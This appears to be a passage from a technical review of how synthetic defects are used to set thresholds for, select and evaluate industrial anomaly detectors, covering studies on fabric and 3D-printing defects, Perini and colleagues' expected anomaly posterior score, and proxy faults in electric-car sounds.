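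Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also perform very differently once they have a threshold. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), one detector's average AUROC was 0.974 and varied by about 0.006 between training runs, but the share of small defects it caught at its threshold ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

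Das and colleagues set thresholds on generated defects, and their average results looked close to those from real defects. But on four of the products, all five detectors they tested had exactly the same F1 score as each other, at 73.17% on fabric, 81.08% on rice, 88.24% on sheet metal and 85.71% on vials. Five different detectors are unlikely to match so exactly by chance. The thresholds were probably so low that every detector flagged every image.

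The numbers fit this explanation. The fabric test includes 90 defective images, and a detector that catches all 90 and raises 66 false alarms gets an F1 score of 73.17%. Flagging everything gives a high F1 score whenever most of the test images are defective. The score would be 88% if 79% of the images were defective, as the sheet metal score would imply, but only 2% in a factory where 1% of products are defective. The small gap between synthetic and real defects is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic thresholds were usable. Reporting the false alarm rate on flawless images would have made the problem obvious.

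A study at a BMW plant has a similar weakness. In *Evaluation of deep unsupervised anomaly detection methods with a data-centric approach*, Zeiser, Özcan and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN-based detector for 3D printing on simulated infrared images and tested it on five kinds of simulated defect. One of their methods sets the threshold automatically at the value that best splits the scores into two groups. It classified 95.3% of the images correctly, but half the images it used to find the split were defective. Because the method always divides the scores in two, on a production line with almost no defects it could split the normal images and flag many of them. Zeiser and colleagues didn't test any of their methods on real defects.

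### Judging synthetic anomalies beforehand

It would help to know which synthetic anomalies are good before using them. Perini, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) propose a quality score for this in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior*. A good synthetic anomaly should differ enough from normal data to be detectable, but still resemble the training data enough to be realistic.

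The score treats the probability that an observation x is an anomaly as uncertain. It starts from a prior guess a, which is the share of anomalies in the training data. It then updates the guess as if someone had seen N(x) similar observations, of which a share c(x) were anomalies. The expected anomaly posterior is the average of the updated estimate:

quality(x) = [ a + N(x) × c(x) ] / [ 1 + N(x) ]

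N(x) depends on how much training data lies near x. It is about 1 where the data are as dense as usual, and 0 far away from them. c(x) comes from an existing detector with score s(x) and threshold λ:

c(x) = 1 − 2^(−(s(x)/λ)²)

This equals one half at the threshold and approaches 1 for very high scores. With a = 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Synthetic anomaly | N(x) | c(x) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
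| Realistic | 1 | 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Unrealistic (far from all training data) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Indistinguishable from normal data | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |

Perini and colleagues proved that the three kinds always come out in this order if the estimates of N and c are accurate and a is below one half.

Perini and colleagues tested the score on 40 image and tabular datasets. In each, they mixed real anomalies with normal observations mislabelled as anomalies and with data from unrelated datasets. The score should rank the real anomalies highest. Its AUROC was 0.803 on images and 0.821 on tabular data, compared with 0.742 and 0.724 for the best of 12 alternatives. They also used the top-ranked third of these anomalies to choose the wording of the text prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on MVTec AD. The AUROC then averaged 0.824, compared with 0.769 when they ranked the anomalies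 at random.

These tests used real anomalies in place of good synthetic ones, so they don't show whether the score can tell a convincing synthetic crack from a slightly unconvincing one. On tiles, the score did worse than random because real defects look so different from flawless tiles that the formula rates them as unrealistic. A picture of a turbine with a bucket broken off might score low for the same reason, even though the owner would want to detect that failure.

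The quality score may also reject the mild defects that Pröll and colleagues found most useful. If N(x) is 1 and a is 5%, a defect that scores twice the detector's threshold has a quality of 0.49, while one that scores half the threshold has a quality of 0.10. The second could be a bad edit that added nothing, or it could be realistic damage that this detector misses and a better one would catch. An engineer needs that kind of damage to compare the two detectors.

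Perini and colleagues also assume that a few labelled real anomalies are available, and use them to set the prior, the threshold λ and the distance at which an observation counts as unrealistic. Without labelled anomalies, the sphere their rule puts around each training observation would be large enough to include about 95% of the others, so hardly any synthetic anomaly would count as unrealistic. An engineer with only normal data would have to choose all three settings another way.

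### Proxy faults in car sounds

Knowledge of how a machine works can also make synthetic anomalies more plausible. In their study of electric-car sounds, Kunte and colleagues based the artificial faults on what acoustic engineers know about cars. Their spectrograms show the loudness of each frequency at each motor speed, and they added one of three kinds of line:

- A line across all frequencies at one motor speed imitates an impact.
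- A line at one frequency, whatever the speed, imitates a constant tone.
- A line at a fixed multiple of the motor speed imitates a fault in a rotating part.

Each line makes the affected part of the sound 12 to 30 decibels louder. Kunte and colleagues altered 100 healthy recordings this way to choose an autoencoder. The table gives the AUROC for each type of test fault.

| Fault | Lowest reconstruction error | Average of all 28 | Chosen with added lines |
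|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Modulation | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whine | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Wind noise | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Electrical switching noise | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| All faults | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error probably performed so badly because it barely compresses the sound. It has one compression step, compared with six in the autoencoder chosen with added lines, so it can copy a fault almost as well as a healthy sound.

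Across the 28 autoencoders, the AUROC on the added lines had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC on all the test faults. In the main experiment, with 400 training sounds, choosing an autoencoder by its AUROC on the lines gave the best one. With 200 or 800 sounds, it gave one whose AUROC on the test faults was 0.01 below the best.

The lines may have worked so well partly because they resemble the test faults. The simulated imbalance, for example, adds tones at one and two times the motor speed, much like the third kind of line. But close resemblance may not be necessary. The autoencoder that Kunte and colleagues chose using only simulated wind noise, a broad rushing sound, did about as well on the other faults as the one chosen with added lines.

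Even the best autoencoder barely detected modulation, a wavering sound caused by tones of nearly the same pitch. The expert panel also judged how strong each fault must be before people notice it, and Kunte and colleagues used only faults at least that strong. Passengers could therefore hear faults that the autoencoder misses.
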